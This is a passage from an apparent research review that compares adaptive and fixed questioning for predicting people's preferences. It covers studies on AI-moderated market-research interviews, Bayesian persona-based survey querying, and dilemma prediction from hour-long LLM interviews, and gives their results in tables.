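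Some other personalisation studies adapt the assistant's behaviour instead of the questions. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained an assistant on simulated interactions with 1,000 invented people, then let it use each user's feedback to adjust when it interrupts, how much it does without asking and how it phrases its messages. In a test, 34 real people reported more satisfaction and trust as the assistant adapted over several sessions. The study is about the benefit of adapting an assistant's behaviour, which does not depend on whether it learned a person's preferences from fixed or adaptive questions.

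### Interviews with and without follow-up questions

A market-research experiment comes closer to isolating adaptive questioning. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, randomly assigned American homeowners to two kinds of spoken interview about windows and doors. GPT-5.1 interviewed 139 people and asked follow-up questions, while another 154 answered a fixed list of questions on the same topics and platform. The fixed list was slightly adaptive, because it skipped some questions depending on whether people had bought windows before and knew the brand. The researchers did not optimise the list for prediction.

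They then built a "digital twin" of each person, a language model that predicts the person's answers from their demographic details and interview transcript. Each twin predicted how the person would rate mailings and commercials and rank advertising claims, none of which had come up in the interview.

| Measure | Fixed questions | Adaptive interview |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken per person | 609 | 952 |
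| Different customer needs found in 24 interviews | 76 | 112 |
| Rating accuracy, demographics only | 0.726 | 0.731 |
| Rating accuracy, with the interview | 0.742 | 0.743 |
| Ranking agreement, with the interview | 0.344 | 0.345 |

For ratings from 1 to 5, accuracy is 1 minus a quarter of the average error. An accuracy of 0.74 means that the twins were off by about one point on average.

The adaptive interviews found about 1.5 times as many customer needs in the same number of interviews, but they did not improve the predictions. A follow-up question can uncover a concern nobody had thought to ask about, such as whether a homeowner can find instructions for installing a window, but that concern may not affect whether the homeowner likes a certain commercial. The measured benefit depends on what the questioner wants to know, as with the ways of scoring the four types of respondent.

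The experiment cannot rule out a small benefit for prediction. The whole interview added about 0.015 to the accuracy achieved with demographic details alone, so any benefit from follow-up questions could not be much larger than that. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could easily miss a difference of that size.

### Predicting answers to a values survey

Only one of these studies compares an adaptive interviewer with an optimised fixed list. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) used the recorded answers of 88,459 people to 91 questions from a large international survey about family, politics, religion and other subjects. Each question had four possible answers. The program had to predict a person's answers to five of the questions after looking up their answers to some of the other 86, so nobody answered an adaptive questionnaire.

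The model represents a respondent as one of 2,058 personas, each describing a real American who had completed a different survey. GPT-5-mini estimated in advance how likely each persona was to give each answer. After every answer, the model uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the personas more likely to give that answer.

The adaptive program asks the question that should most reduce uncertainty about the five target answers. The fixed list uses the same model and objective, but its questions are chosen one at a time before any answers are known. The researchers tested both methods on 17,692 people whose answers they had not used to fit the model. The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each method gave to a person's actual answer. Random guessing would score 25%.

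| Questions asked | Random questions | Optimised fixed list | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.1% |
| 10 | 36.0% | 36.1% | 36.6% |
| 15 | 36.2% | 37.1% | 36.8% |
| 20 | 36.4% | 37.6% | 36.8% |
| 50 | 36.8% | 37.2% | 36.9% |
| 86 (all) | 36.9% | 36.9% | 36.9% |

The adaptive program scores higher than the fixed list with 5 or 10 questions and lower from 15 onwards. Its best score is also lower than the fixed list's score with 20 questions. With simulated respondents whose answers followed the model exactly, adapting was better at every length short of the full 86 questions.

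Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to errors in the model. Real people do not match any persona exactly. After a few answers, the adaptive program may concentrate on the wrong personas and choose its next questions to distinguish between them, while the fixed list continues to cover different subjects. Predictions are also worse with all 86 answers than with the best 20, which is another sign of errors in the model. With a correct model, extra answers could not make predictions worse on average.

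These figures compare two particular ways of choosing questions with an imperfect model, so they do not imply that the instance gap is below 1. The differences are also small in this case, at most 0.8 percentage points between the two methods and 2.2 points between 5 fixed questions and 20.

### What answers about values leave out

Answers to a values survey help to predict other answers to the same survey, but predicting what the person would do when two values conflict is a harder test. Su, Liu and Hu (2026) ran such a test with 46 people in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*. A language model interviewed each person in writing for about an hour, with ten main questions on fixed subjects and three to five follow-ups based on the answers. The participants then answered 25 everyday dilemmas with no correct answer, and GPT-5 tried to predict these answers from the interviews.

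For comparison, 26 of the participants also answered four fixed follow-up questions. The researchers wrote these themselves, for instance about a forced compromise or a time when the person broke a rule, but did not optimise them.

| Information given to GPT-5 | People | Score on the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Main questions and adaptive follow-ups | 26 | 0.402 |
| Main questions and fixed follow-ups | 26 | 0.394 |
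| Main questions and adaptive follow-ups | 46 | 0.400 |
| Nothing about the person | 46 | 0.392 |
| No model, using the other participants' most common answer | 46 | 0.407 |

The score is close to the share of dilemmas predicted correctly, with partial credit for one question that asks for a ranking. The difference in score between adaptive and fixed follow-ups is 0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.028 to 0.042). Participants answered the fixed follow-ups after the dilemmas, so the dilemmas may have influenced those answers. The fixed follow-ups and their answers were also somewhat shorter than the adaptive ones.

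The interviews did contain information about the participants. When GPT-5 was allowed two guesses, it identified a person's self-reported Myers–Briggs personality type 33% of the time without the adaptive follow-ups and 54% of the time with them. However, this information hardly helped with the dilemmas.

To find out why, Su and colleagues had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, search the transcripts for evidence about each multiple-choice dilemma. In 85% of GPT-5's errors, it found nothing that distinguished the person's choice from the other options. In a separate check, it read the transcripts without seeing the participants' answers or the predictions. It found relevant evidence for 52% of the person-dilemma pairs, but an explicit statement about that kind of situation in only 9 of 782. Where there was evidence, the option it favored matched the person's choice 35% of the time, compared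 with 48% for the most common answer.

So the weak predictions come mostly from the questions, not from how GPT-5 used the answers. Someone who says that loyalty and honesty both matter to them has not said whether they would report a friend who cheated. Adaptive follow-ups that ask for more detail about loyalty in general would produce more text without revealing this. A useful follow-up would have to present a similar conflict, but an interviewer that does not know which decisions it must predict has no particular reason to ask about that one.

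People may also misstate their own rules. One participant in Li and colleagues' study wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". A survey that asked only for general principles would have missed this exception.

Fixed surveys measure how common each answer is. In the study of dilemmas, the other participants' most common answer predicted a person's choices as accurately as an hour-long interview with that person. A developer who wants an AI system to handle a known set of dilemmas as most people would can therefore ask a sample of people about them. This works less well for people who disagree with the majority, and it doesn't cover dilemmas left out of the survey.

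Evidence is mixed on how far survey answers carry over to new subjects. Deng and colleagues cite a study by Park and others, in which digital twins built from two-hour interviews predicted people's survey answers better than twins built only from demographic details. But the interviews covered many of the same subjects as the survey, including political views and family background. Deng and colleagues also cite 19 preregistered studies by Peng and others, in which twins given a person's answers to an extensive survey were no more accurate than twins given only demographic details.

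In their own experiment, a more relevant question helped. Predictions of how a person would rate a commercial or mailing improved when the twin also received that person's reaction to another item of the same type. A fixed questionnaire can include such a question for everyone, provided its author knows in advance what kind of judgment the answers should predict.
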